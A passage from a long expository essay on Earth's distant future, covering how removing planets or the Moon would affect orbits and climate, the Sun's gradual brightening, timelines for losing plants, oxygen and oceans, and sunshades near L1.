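where n is the remnant's average angular speed around the Sun, m the swarm's mass, M☉ the Sun's mass and e the eccentricity of the remnant's orbit. This comes to about 0.7 arcseconds a year, more than relativity adds. The gap between the remnant's rate and Jupiter's would fall by half, leaving it smaller than in Laskar's simulations without relativity. Over billions of years, the remnant would probably become unstable. The neighbours could avoid this by keeping collectors out of the range of distances it crosses, from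 0.31 to 0.47 AU, or by dismantling it too.

If the swarm's builders wanted more rock, they would turn to Venus, which holds about four fifths of the rocky material outside Earth. Most planetary collisions with Earth in Kaib and Raymond's simulations involved Venus, so removing it would eliminate the most likely source of a collision. Removing Venus would also change Earth's climate cycles, because the 400,000-year cycle comes mainly from the combined effects of Venus and Jupiter.

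### Moving or removing the giant planets

A small change to Neptune's orbit can endanger the inner planets, even though Neptune is thirty times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Brown and Rein (2022), in *On the long-term stability of the Solar System*, ran 2,880 simulations of the Solar System for up to 4.8 billion years, each after a passing star had disturbed it by a different amount. Changing the size of Neptune's orbit by about 0.1% made instability roughly ten times as likely, and changing it by 10% made almost every simulated system unstable.

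A change of 0.1% is about 0.03 AU, or 4.5 million km. *Future trajectories of the Solar System* (2023) gives the same figure, but Kaib and Raymond write 0.3 AU, which is ten times too large. The disturbance affects the inner planets indirectly, by changing the rates at which all the orbits turn. This can bring two planets into resonance, where their rates match closely enough for small pulls to build up. Brown and Rein altered only Neptune's orbit in a further 240 simulations, and changes of around 0.1% were again enough to disturb the pattern of resonances among the inner planets.

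The direction of the change matters too. Neptune takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. In Kaib and Raymond's simulations, 3.8% of systems became unstable when a passing star changed this ratio to 1.92, compared with 58% when it changed the ratio to 2.00, where the two planets' pulls on each other repeat at the same points in their orbits. Moving Neptune outwards by about 0.4 AU would raise the ratio to 2.00.

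Mining could accidentally move Neptune, as it could an asteroid, if most of the material left from the same side. Changing Neptune's speed by 2.7 m/s along its direction of travel would shift its orbit by 0.1%. Miners would cause this by sending 0.05% of the planet's mass, about three quarters of the mass of the Moon, in one direction, if that material still moved at 5 km/s after escaping Neptune's gravity.

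Even if the material leaves equally in all directions, mining weakens a planet's pull on the others. For two widely spaced planets, Brown and Rein give the rate at which the inner orbit turns as approximately

g₁ = ¾ μ₂ n₁ α³,

where μ₂ is the outer planet's mass relative to the Sun's, n₁ is the inner planet's average angular speed and α is the ratio of the inner orbit's size to the outer one's. Halving the outer planet's mass halves the rate. Jupiter causes about 1.5 of the 5.58 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit turns each year, more than the present gap of 1.33 between Mercury's rate and Jupiter's. Jupiter's own rate would change as well, so this does not prove that the two would meet. It does suggest that neighbours who plan to remove both planets should start with Mercury.

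Removing a planet slowly can disturb Earth's orbit more than removing it quickly. As the masses change, the planets may pass through resonances, and a slow passage gives their gravitational pulls more time to build up. These resonances act over hundreds of thousands of years or longer. If the swarm's builders dismantled Jupiter in a few thousand years, which the Sun's full output would allow, the planets would probably pass through the resonances with little effect on Earth. If the builders took millions of years, or stopped with Jupiter half dismantled, they would have to check that the altered masses did not create a dangerous resonance.

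Horner and colleagues simulated moving Jupiter rather than removing it. They ran 159,201 versions of the solar system for ten million years each, with Jupiter starting between 3.2 and 7.2 AU from the Sun and its eccentricity between 0 and 0.4. About 74% became unstable. That share overstates the danger from a small change, because many of the simulated orbits were far more elongated than Jupiter's present one, which has an eccentricity of 0.05. Still, moving Jupiter inwards by only 0.2 AU, to about 5 AU, might make the solar system catastrophically unstable.

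In simulations where the planets' orbits stayed stable, Earth's eccentricity usually remained below 0.1, which changes average yearly sunlight by no more than 0.5%. The timing of its climate cycles varied more. With Jupiter closer than 4 AU, Earth's main eccentricity cycles took 50,000 to 100,000 years. With Jupiter farther out, they took 100,000 to 150,000 years, and there were also cycles of one to two million years. Earth's present cycles fall in the middle of the simulated range, so Earth does not seem to depend on Jupiter's exact position.

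Removing all four giant planets might even make Earth's orbit safer. Passing stars affect the inner planets mainly by disturbing the outer ones, and without Jupiter there would be no resonance between it and Mercury. But Laskar, Brown and Rein, Horner and colleagues, and Kaib and Raymond all started their simulations with eight planets at their present masses, and none simulated dismantling planets to build a swarm. Their results can be used to identify dangerous changes, but not to estimate the odds for a particular construction plan.

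### Removing the Moon

The Sun and Moon pull on the bulge around Earth's equator, which makes the planet's axis trace a circle about every 26,000 years. Without the Moon, the circle would take much longer, about 68,000 years at today's tilt with the values used in *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* (Li and Batygin, 2014). The other planets make the plane of Earth's orbit wobble, and one of the main wobbles takes about 69,000 years. Because the two periods nearly match, small changes in tilt could build up.

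Researchers have disagreed about how far the axis would tip. In 1993, Laskar, Joutel and Robutel found that a moonless Earth's tilt could vary between 0° and 85°. Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers simulated the changes directly in *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth* (2012) and found a much smaller range. The tilt never reached 40° in their simulations of 100 million years, according to Live Science's *Alien Planets May Not Need Big Moons to Support Life*.

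Li and Batygin show that the two results are compatible. The tilt can wander across the range from 0° to 45° in about 7.5 million years, and from 65° to 85° in about 10 million. The resonances between these two zones are much weaker, so getting from 45° to 65° takes around two billion years. Earth starts at 23°, so it would probably stay in the lower zone until the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

Once Earth's tilt exceeds 57°, the poles receive more sunlight over a year than the equator, according to *How common are Earth-Moon planetary systems?* (2011). Even at 45°, the Arctic Circle would move down to the latitude of Minneapolis, and everywhere north of it would have days without sunset in summer and days without sunrise in winter. Li and Batygin conclude that the tilt would change slowly enough for Earth to remain habitable in the long run. Farming and wildlife would have to shift, but they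 would have millions of years to do so.

Dismantling the Moon would endanger Earth more through falling debris than through changes to Earth's orbit. If one thousandth of the Moon fell to Earth, the impacts would release more energy than it takes to boil the oceans, although much of the heat would escape to space. Earth moves at only about 12 metres per second around the centre of mass it shares with the Moon, so even if the Moon suddenly vanished, the average sunlight reaching Earth would change by less than 0.2%.

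Neighbours who wanted to use the Moon's material could leave it in orbit around Earth. A ring of habitats with the same mass, distance and orbital tilt as the Moon would have the same average effect on Earth's axis. At half that distance, about one eighth of the mass would be enough, although the habitats would need protection from collisions. Leaving the Moon alone would be simpler, and would mean forgoing only about 1% of the rocky material outside Earth.

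### How soon Earth would feel the effects

| Time after the change | Effect on Earth |
| --- | --- |
| Days | Tides shrink by about two thirds if the Moon is gone |
| Tens to hundreds of thousands of years | Ice ages follow different cycles if Venus or Jupiter is gone |
| Millions of years | Without the Moon, the axis can tip as far as 45° |
| Usually hundreds of millions of years or more | Planets may collide if a giant planet's orbit has shifted |

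The time before a collision varies widely. In Kaib and Raymond's simulations, the median delay between a star's passage and the loss of the first planet was about 1.7 billion years. Disruptions that eventually removed more than one planet often came sooner, with over a third beginning within 100 million years. Some of Brown and Rein's simulated systems broke up almost immediately after a much larger change, of 10% or more, to Neptune's orbit.

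A mistake in mining Neptune could therefore endanger Earth long after the miners had gone. It would be easy to detect at the time, since a 0.1% shift in Neptune's orbit is millions of kilometres. The miners could correct it before they finished by sending a similar amount of material in the opposite direction.

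## The Sun's brightening and the end of an untended Earth

Sunlight on Earth will increase even if nobody moves a planet or builds a collector, because the Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years. If a reserve lasted that long, this brightening alone would use up the whole 1% margin for its climate.

If nobody shaded Earth, moved it or managed its air, the planet would lose different things at different times:

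| What ends | Main cause | Estimated time from now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life outdoors for people on most land | Heat on a supercontinent | About 250 million years |
| Land plants | Too little carbon dioxide, or heat | 0.5 to 1.9 billion years |
| Breathable air | Decline of photosynthesis | About 1 billion years |
| Oceans | Moist or runaway greenhouse | Loss begins in 1 to 2.6 billion years |

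### Why the Sun brightens

The Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium in its core. Four hydrogen nuclei make one helium nucleus, so the number of particles in the core falls, and fewer particles exert less pressure at the same temperature. The weight of the layers above then squeezes the core, which becomes denser and hotter. Higher temperatures speed up fusion, so the Sun brightens as it uses up its fuel.

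In 1981, the astrophysicist Douglas Gough summarised the increase in a formula that climate researchers still use. Counting from today, it is

L(t) = L☉ / (1 − 0.4 t/t☉),

where L☉ is the Sun's present output, t is the time from now and t☉ is the Sun's present age, 4.57 billion years. The table adds the warming that the energy-balance rule gives for a surface at 288 K, before feedbacks.

| Time from now | Extra sunlight | Warming by the simple rule |
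| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million years | 0.9% | 0.6 K |
| 500 million years | 4.6% | 3.2 K |
| 1 billion years | 9.6% | 6.7 K |
| 1.5 billion years | 15% | 10 K |
| 2 billion years | 21% | 14 K |

Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, used a full computer model of the Sun and got nearly the same rate, 10% over the next billion years. The two results are still close for 5.4 billion years from now, when the Sun is 84% brighter than today in their model and 90% brighter by Gough's formula. In both, the Sun began with about 70% of its present output. The brightening is the best-understood part of Earth's distant future, and most of the disagreement is about how the planet will respond.

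### Earth's slow thermostat

The simple rule leaves out two large, opposing effects. Water vapour amplifies the warming, and rock weathering reduces it by removing carbon dioxide.

*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) describes how weathering counteracts warming. Carbon dioxide from volcanoes dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where shell-building organisms turn them into calcium carbonate. This settles on the seafloor, and plate movement drags some of it into the mantle, where heat releases the carbon dioxide again. The reaction with rock speeds up as the climate warms, removing more carbon dioxide from the air. This weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet.

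Earth's history suggests that something of this kind works. With today's atmosphere but only 70% of today's sunlight, the simple rule puts the average surface temperature at about 263 K, well below freezing. Yet water flowed on Earth more than four billion years ago, probably in part because the air held much more carbon dioxide.

The cycle takes around half a million years to respond, so it could not protect Earth from a swarm whose waste heat arrived within a few years. It is fast enough to offset the Sun's gradual brightening, but only while there is carbon dioxide left to remove. Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model, using two extreme cases to bracket the possible futures. In one, carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million (ppm), close to today's level, and the planet warms. In the other, weathering removes just enough carbon dioxide to hold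 the average temperature at 288 K.

| Time from now | Extra sunlight in their model | Temperature at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide needed to hold 288 K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | None | 288 K (15 °C) | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 billion years | 4.4% | 296 K (23 °C) | 135 ppm |
| 1 billion years | 9.1% | 301 K (28 °C) | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 billion years | 14.3% | 309 K (36 °C) | 6 ppm |
| 2 billion years | 20% | 348 K (75 °C) | 0.45 ppm |

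If carbon dioxide stays fixed, the planet warms over the first 1.5 billion years by a little more than twice what the simple rule predicts, then by another 39 K over the next half billion years. If the thermostat lowers carbon dioxide instead, only 0.45 ppm is left after two billion years, and removing it would cool the planet by only about 8 K.

### When people can no longer live outdoors

The movement of continents may make most land too hot for people long before the Sun's brightening alone would. The continents move by a few centimetres a year, and geologists expect them to join into a supercontinent again. In *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (2023), Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues simulated the climate of one possible version, Pangea Ultima. It would form in about 250 million years, when the Sun will be about 2.5% brighter.

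By the simple rule, that much extra sunlight warms Earth by less than 2 K. The supercontinent causes the rest of the warming. Much of its land is too far from the sea for the water to moderate the summers, and its formation causes volcanic eruptions that add carbon dioxide to the air. Farnsworth and colleagues expect background carbon dioxide levels of 410 to 816 ppm. They compared the simulated climate with what mammals' bodies can tolerate, using air temperature, an index of heat and humidity, and the wet-bulb temperature, which shows whether sweating can still cool the skin. They concluded that mammals would probably die out.

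Many mammals die if temperatures stay above 40 °C for long periods, according to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*, which adds that the researchers consider their predictions uncertain. Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction* reports that up to 92% of Earth could become uninhabitable for mammals. If that share applies to land and the land area stays the same, the remaining 8% would be about 12 million square kilometres, somewhat more than Europe. People with air conditioning could live in more places, but their livestock and the wild mammals around them would also need help.

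The date also depends on where the continents move. Some geologists expect them to gather around the Arctic instead, which would probably leave much more land cool enough for mammals. A supercontinent eventually breaks up, so the worst heat might pass.

Without a supercontinent, Earth would reach a similar limit later as the Sun brightens. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with fixed carbon dioxide, the planet passes Balbi and Lingam's 12 K limit for humans about 900 million years from now. If weathering holds the temperature down by removing carbon dioxide, people could stay outdoors for longer, but their crops would run short of the gas.

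### When plants starve or overheat

Most plants, including wheat, rice and nearly all trees, use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which works badly when carbon dioxide is scarce. Maize, sugar cane and many tropical grasses use another form, C4, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and so works with much less of it in the air.

In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield made the first well-known estimate of when plants would run out of carbon dioxide. They assumed that plants die out below 150 ppm, a limit suited to C3 plants, and calculated that Earth would reach it in 100 million years. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting used a better climate model and noted that C4 plants could survive down to about 10 ppm, which moved the end of plant life to 900 million years from now. If plants avoided starvation, heat would kill them in about 1.5 billion years, when Earth's average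 temperature would exceed 323 K (50 °C).

*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lists ten later estimates, all between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the ten used the same two numbers for weathering as Caldeira and Kasting. Haqq-Misra and Wolf add that many studies in this field were not independent checks, because they used the same simple climate model or closely related ones.

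The two numbers appear in the standard weathering formula:

W/W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β.

W is the rate at which weathering removes carbon dioxide, T is the surface temperature, and p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil. W₀, T₀ and p₀ are their pre-industrial reference values. Tₑ is the warming that makes weathering 2.7 times as fast, and β measures how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide.

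Over millions of years, weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes release. If volcanic output stays constant, W must stay equal to W₀, so soil carbon dioxide must fall whenever the planet warms. Caldeira and Kasting's values were equivalent to a Tₑ of 13.7 K and a β of 0.25, with which 10 K of warming cuts soil carbon dioxide to about 5% of its reference level. More recent studies of past climates suggest a Tₑ of around 31 K and a β of around 0.41. With those values, the same warming leaves about 46%, so plants are far less likely to starve for carbon dioxide, but the planet gets hotter.

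Graham and colleagues also modelled how plants affect weathering. Roots and the organisms around them keep carbon dioxide in the soil at about ten times its level in the air, which speeds up weathering. As plants decline, the soil loses this extra carbon dioxide and weathering slows. In a simulation with the newer values, carbon dioxide in the air stops falling after about 1.1 billion years, then rises for a time. Heat kills the plants after 1.8 billion years. With Caldeira and Kasting's values, the plants starve of carbon dioxide after 1.3 billion years.

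Graham and colleagues found that plants last another 0.55 to 1.86 billion years across the full range of weathering values they tested. Most recent data favour a weaker response of weathering to temperature, but one 2022 study found a strong one, so the team does not rule out plants starving for lack of carbon dioxide.

Part of the extension comes from looser limits on what plants can survive. In the model, C4 plants starve at 2.9 ppm of carbon dioxide instead of 10, and the heat limit is 338 K (65 °C) instead of 323 K (50 °C). The higher heat limit is based on a grass that lives near hot springs, which stayed healthy for weeks while its roots spent ten hours a day at 65 °C. But the grass needed the help of a fungus carrying a virus, and surviving hot soil for part of each day is much easier than living on a planet whose average temperature is 65 °C. A plant from Death Valley, California,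 photosynthesises fastest at 47 °C, which makes the old limit of 50 °C look too strict. Using either of the older limits would shorten the plants' future by up to a few hundred million years.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf reached similar dates with their three-dimensional model. If carbon dioxide stays constant, Earth warms past 323 K after 1.68 billion years and 338 K after 1.87 billion. If the temperature stays constant, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years, 2.9 ppm after 1.64 billion and 1 ppm after 1.84 billion. They suggest that cacti and similar plants might survive down to 1 ppm, because these plants take in carbon dioxide at night and some can reuse the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Some water plants can also use carbon dissolved in the sea. They call the 1 ppm limit tentative because there isn't enough laboratory data to test it.

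The dates for the heat limits, 1.68 and 1.87 billion years, are less precise than they look. The model has no simulations between 1.5 and 2 billion years, and a straight line between those two points gives exactly these dates. With carbon dioxide fixed, the climate warms by 39 K over that interval. If most of the warming comes in one sudden jump, as it did in an earlier version of the model, both limits could fall anywhere between the two simulations.

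A reserve could also lose almost all its forests before the last plants die. In Graham and colleagues' two main simulations, C3 plants, which include almost all trees as well as wheat, rice and potatoes, die out after 0.5 and 0.8 billion years, while other plants survive. Evolution might prevent this loss, because C4 photosynthesis appeared only about 30 million years ago and has since evolved independently at least 62 times. Trees have hundreds of millions of years to evolve a similar adaptation, although very few have done so yet.

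### When the oxygen runs out

Plants and algae produce Earth's oxygen, while decay, volcanic gases and the weathering of rocks use it up. If photosynthesis stopped, the volcanic gases and rocks would consume the existing oxygen over millions of years.

Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated when that will happen. Their model tracks carbon, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur through the air, sea and crust, and includes methane and the exchange of material with the mantle. They simulated the period from 600 million years ago to the present about 400,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as volcanic output. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future.

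In Ozaki and Reinhard's simulations, oxygen stays above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It stays above 10% for 1.05 billion years, so the final collapse is quick by geological standards. Oxygen then falls to less than a millionth of its present level while methane builds up, and the air may fill with an organic haze. When they repeated the simulations with a Sun that never brightened, oxygen showed no long-term decline.

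Falling oxygen would endanger people before it reached either threshold. The highest permanent town, La Rinconada in Peru, lies about 5,100 m above sea level, where the air holds a little over half as much oxygen as at the coast. Few people could live with much less, and nobody could survive on a tenth of today's oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard chose their thresholds partly to find out how long distant astronomers could detect oxygen on a planet like Earth.

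Ozaki and Reinhard consider the loss of oxygen inevitable but its timing uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much oxygen-consuming material will rise from the mantle to the surface. Removing land plants from their model hardly changed the date, with oxygen still lasting 1.04 billion years because photosynthesis continued in the sea. Later studies of plants make the timing more uncertain. Ozaki and Reinhard assumed that weathering responds fairly strongly to temperature, so plants in their model run short of carbon dioxide early. If Graham and colleagues are right about weathering, photosynthesis could last longer and might keep the air breathable beyond 1.1 billion years. Neither Graham and colleagues nor Haqq-Misra and Wolf calculated how oxygen would change, so their studies do not show how much longer.

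### When Earth loses its oceans

Earth can lose its oceans slowly in a moist greenhouse or quickly in a runaway greenhouse. Which comes first, and when, depends heavily on the climate model.

The simplest models treat the whole planet as one average column of air. *The runaway greenhouse radius inflation effect* (2019) uses a model of this kind, in which a runaway greenhouse starts at 6% more sunlight than today. The Sun will be that bright in about 650 million years, according to Gough's formula. The surface would then heat up to around 1,700 K.

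Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, showed why a single-column model dates the runaway too early. The runaway limit, about 282 W/m² in their work, applies to air saturated with water vapour, and Earth's air is not saturated everywhere. Air rises near the equator, loses its water as rain, and sinks over the subtropics as dry air, which lets more heat escape. In their three-dimensional model, these dry regions delay the runaway until Earth receives an average of 375 W/m² of sunlight, 10% more than today, which is at least a billion years away.

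In the simulations, clouds moved higher, where they trapped more heat than they reflected away. Earlier researchers had expected thicker clouds to protect the planet by reflecting more sunlight. The upper atmosphere also stayed so cold and dry that Earth did not lose its oceans to a moist greenhouse first.

Eric Wolf and Brian Toon got the opposite order in 2015 with another three-dimensional model. According to Haqq-Misra and Wolf's summary, the climate jumped abruptly into a moist greenhouse at 12.5% more sunlight. Serious water loss began at 19%, and they concluded that Earth would become uninhabitable about 2.1 billion years from now. A runaway did not start even at 21%, about 2.2 billion years from now. (Researchers use slightly different brightening formulas. Gough's would put 21% about 200 million years earlier.)

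More recent work has not settled the matter. *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* (2024) finds that, with 20% more sunlight, a planet would have an average temperature of only 319 K with life and 308 K without it. The table compares results for an Earth-like planet with carbon dioxide near today's level, including some from older models that Graham and colleagues list.

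| Extra sunlight | Model | Average surface temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Leconte and colleagues, 2013 | 335 K |
| 10% | Wolf and colleagues, 2018 | 307 K |
| 12.5% | Wolf and Toon, 2015 | 332 K |
| 14.3% | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026 | 309 K |
| 20% | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026 | 348 K |
| 20% | *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres*, 2024 | 319 K |

Wolf and Toon used an older version of the model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf used. The newer version, which treats radiation, snow and the ocean differently, produces a planet 23 K cooler even with more sunlight. Such a large difference between versions suggests that the date of the jump is still very uncertain.

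Water vapour probably explains much of the spread. *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* attributes its cooler result to drier air, with about 250 kg of water above each square metre, compared with 2,500 kg in Wolf and Toon's simulation with the Sun 21% brighter. But because of the water vapour feedback, the difference in water is partly a result of the difference in temperature. The same feedback can turn a small disagreement between models about clouds or rainfall into a very large one about temperature.

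The threshold for a runaway greenhouse also depends on the arrangement of land and sea. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) puts it at about 30% more sunlight than today for a planet that is wet everywhere, and 80% more for one with water only near the poles. The Sun will be 30% brighter in about 2.6 billion years.

This disagreement affects the other dates too. If Leconte and colleagues are right and carbon dioxide stays near today's level, the runaway greenhouse would begin in little more than a billion years. Plants would then die out before the 1.8 billion years that Graham and colleagues calculated. Strong weathering could delay the runaway by removing carbon dioxide, but that might leave too little for plants to survive.

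A moist greenhouse empties the oceans very slowly. *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (2017) estimates that a planet at about 355 K would take around a billion years to lose an ocean like Earth's. Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate three billion years for their hottest case, 348 K. A runaway greenhouse is much faster. If Earth absorbed 10 W/m² more than it could radiate, the oceans would turn to steam in roughly 23,000 years. Most of the steam would stay in the atmosphere for far longer, but nothing could live beneath it. If the runaway came late, some microbes might survive near the poles and on high mountains until about 2.8 billion years from now.

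### When the Sun becomes a red giant

The Sun will keep brightening for billions of years after Earth becomes uninhabitable. About 5.4 billion years from now, it will run out of hydrogen at its centre and start fusing hydrogen in a shell around the core. The core will contract further, while the outer layers expand, cool and redden. In Schröder and Smith's model, the Sun, by then a red giant, reaches its greatest size 7.59 billion years from now, when it is 256 times as wide and 2,730 times as bright as it is today. Its radius is then 1.2 AU, so its surface lies beyond Earth's present orbit.

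Schröder and Smith conclude that the Sun will become a red giant and swallow Earth. The Sun will have lost a third of its mass by then, and its weaker gravity alone would let Earth's orbit widen to 1.5 AU. But Earth's gravity will also raise a bulge on the Sun. Because the Sun will rotate only once in several thousand years, the bulge will lag behind Earth and pull it back. The thin gas around the Sun will slow Earth further. To survive, a planet would need to orbit at least 1.15 AU from the Sun today.

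Earth survives in other models. *Population synthesis of exoplanets accounting for orbital variations due to stellar evolution* (2023) puts it 1.92 AU from a white dwarf, the small dense remnant of the Sun. The model leaves out the pull of the bulge, but its red giant is small enough that including that pull would probably not change the outcome. Whether Earth survives depends on how large the Sun grows and how much mass it loses first, both of which researchers have to estimate from other stars. *Residual eccentricity of an Earth-like planet orbiting a red giant Sun* (2023) adds that random movements of gas inside the giant would slightly disturb Earth's orbit, making the time of any collision harder to predict.

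Even if Earth escaped being engulfed by the expanding Sun, nothing on its surface would survive. At 1.5 AU, Earth would still receive about 1,200 times as much sunlight as it does now. If it reflected the same share of that light as it does today, its effective temperature would be around 1,500 K, hot enough to melt basalt.

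## Shading Earth, moving it or taking matter from the Sun

People, or their neighbours, could keep Earth habitable beyond that schedule by blocking part of the sunlight, moving Earth farther from the Sun, or removing matter from the Sun so that it shines less brightly. The Sun brightens so slowly that they would have hundreds of millions of years to respond. A fair test for all three methods is a Sun 10% brighter than today's, for which Gough's formula gives a date about a billion years from now. A shade would then have to block 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the light to return Earth's sunlight to today's level.

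### A shade near L1

A shade must orbit the Sun once a year, as Earth does, to stay between the two. An object closer to the Sun would normally take less time, but at L1, 1.5 million km from Earth toward the Sun, Earth's gravity offsets just enough of the Sun's pull that the object also takes a year.

Most sunshade designs are meant to counter present-day climate change. *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft* (Angel, 2006) describes the best-known one, a cloud of thin transparent discs that would block 1.8% of sunlight. Each disc would weigh a gram and the whole cloud about 20 million tonnes, so it would contain some 20 trillion discs. Electromagnetic launchers would send them up in stacks of 800,000, which would require 25 million launches. Angel thought the project might take 25 years and cost a few trillion dollars.

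The discs weigh about 4 g per square metre, according to *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point* (Sánchez and McInnes, 2015). Their total area is therefore around 5 million km². Blocking 9.1% of sunlight would take five times the area and mass, or about 25 million km² (roughly the area of North America) and 100 million tonnes.

Sunlight pushes on a shade, and a shade this thin is light enough for the push to matter. Holding an opaque shade of 25 million km² at L1 with ion engines would use about 130 million tonnes of propellant a year, more than the shade weighs. Designers avoid this by placing the shade closer to the Sun, where the Sun's stronger pull balances the push. A shade there has to be larger to block the same share of sunlight, but it can be thinner. Sánchez and McInnes find that the total mass is lowest at 2.44 million km from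 Earth, where blocking 1.7% of sunlight takes 240 million tonnes of perfect mirror or 40 million tonnes of black film. Angel's discs can be even lighter because they bend sunlight only enough to miss Earth, so it barely pushes them.

Other designers expect heavier craft. *Realistic sunshade system at L1 for global temperature control* (2021) estimates that 1.5 billion solar sails with a total area of 3.75 million km² would weigh 34 to 83 million tonnes. At that weight per square kilometre, a shade for the brighter Sun would weigh several hundred million tonnes.

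István Szapudi has proposed a much lighter shade, tethered to an asteroid on its sunward side so that the Sun's pull on the asteroid balances the push of sunlight on the shade. Astronomy's *Could massive sunshields in space stop global warming?* gives the shade and tether a combined mass of 35,000 tons, with a tether up to 1.6 million km long. But if the tether snapped, Earth would lose the whole shade, whereas a cloud of discs loses one disc at a time.

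Any of these shades needs regular steering, because L1 is unstable. If a disc drifts slightly towards the Sun, the Sun's pull on it grows relative to Earth's and the disc drifts farther. A drift towards Earth grows in the same way. At L1, an error in position doubles about every 16 days, so an error of one kilometre becomes a thousand in roughly five months. Errors grow more slowly farther sunward, but they still need correcting every few weeks. Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) describes a 2,000 km shade that would do this with thrusters. Angel's discs need no fuel, because they steer by changing how hard sunlight pushes on them.

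Angel expects the discs to last 50 years, so the larger shade would need about 2 million tonnes of new ones every year, twice the yearly launch mass in SpaceX's example for its data centres. Nearly all the work would be this maintenance, because the shade would need to grow very little to keep pace with the brightening Sun. Jebari and Sandberg (2022), in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, calculate that adding one section 100 m square each year would be enough for the next billion years. (They give its weight as 15 kg, but their figure for a complete shade implies about 160 kg.) They suggest that machines able to copy themselves could mine asteroids and send the replacement discs.

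Dimming sunlight evenly to offset greenhouse warming leaves the high latitudes too warm and the subtropics too cool, a side effect discussed by Sánchez and McInnes. This happens because greenhouse warming and dimming affect the planet in different patterns. The problem is less serious when a shade offsets a brightening Sun, because a brighter Sun increases sunlight by the same proportion everywhere, and a shade that removes the added light in the same proportion cancels the increase almost exactly.

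### When an old shade fails

A shade blocks the extra sunlight but doesn't stop the Sun from brightening, so the longer it works, the more damage its failure does. If the shade failed after 100 million years, sunlight on Earth would increase by less than 1%, but after a billion years it would increase by 10% within the few months that the discs took to drift away. Climate researchers call the effect of suddenly stopping such a scheme "termination shock".

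Earth would then absorb an extra 24 W/m², about nine times the net heating effect of all human influences on today's climate. The top hundred metres of the ocean would warm by almost 2 K in the first year, and the land would warm faster. With carbon dioxide at today's level, Earth would end up about 13 K warmer than now in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, and at the edge of a runaway greenhouse in the model Leconte and colleagues used. Even the milder result exceeds Balbi and Lingam's limit for humans. Plants and animals that had lived under a shade would not have adapted to this much sunlight, whereas on an unshaded Earth it would have arrived over a billion years, as life evolved and the planet's chemistry slowly adjusted.

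People on Earth would have years to respond to a failing shade if they still had a space industry. The obvious precaution would be to keep a spare cloud of folded shades ready near L1. An old shade is most dangerous to a reserve whose people no longer know how to replace it.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* proposes blocking the Sun completely and lighting Earth artificially to keep it habitable once the Sun becomes a red giant. If that shade failed, everything on the surface would die within hours, so the paper adds an emergency shade that could hover 2,000 km above the ground for a month, powered by 3,400 tonnes of antimatter.

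### Carbon dioxide under the shade

Shading controls how much sunlight reaches Earth, but plants also need carbon dioxide. Weathering removes the gas faster only when the planet warms, so a shade built early would help keep it in the air. Ozaki and Reinhard's results suggest that an early shade would preserve the oxygen too.

Maintaining the supply of carbon dioxide is harder. Volcanoes return it to the air, but they depend on Earth's internal heat, which is slowly running out. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* puts the end of plate tectonics about 1.45 billion years from now. After that, weathering would keep burying carbon, but little would return to the air. Plants would starve and the planet would cool, even under ordinary sunlight.

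Jebari and Sandberg suggest releasing carbon dioxide from carbonate rocks by heating them, as cement makers do with limestone. By their figures, weathering removes about 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year and human activity now releases about 7 billion, so about one thirty-fifth of present emissions would replace the entire volcanic supply. Heating that much limestone needs roughly 0.1 terawatts, half a percent of the world's energy use in 2019, if none of the heat is wasted. The operators would have to keep the leftover lime from reabsorbing the gas. If they stopped work, a carbon shortage would take many thousands of years to develop because of the carbon already in the oceans and air.

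*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* proposes keeping plate tectonics going instead, by sinking containers of antimatter through the crust inside blobs of molten iron. This would take 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year to replace the 47 terawatts of heat that Earth's interior now gives off. It would also maintain mountain building and nutrient recycling, but limestone would be a far easier way to supply carbon dioxide alone.

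A shade built late could cool Earth too much. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, if nobody intervenes for a billion years and weathering holds the temperature at 288 K, only 34 ppm of carbon dioxide remains. Reducing sunlight to today's level with so little carbon dioxide in the air would cool Earth by something like 13 K, well beyond the cooling of the last ice age. The builders would have to extend the shade gradually while they added carbon dioxide. Bringing the air back to 400 ppm would take about 780 billion tonnes of carbon, or a little over a century of human emissions at Jebari and Sandberg's rate, plus more to replace what the oceans absorbed.

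### Moving Earth outwards

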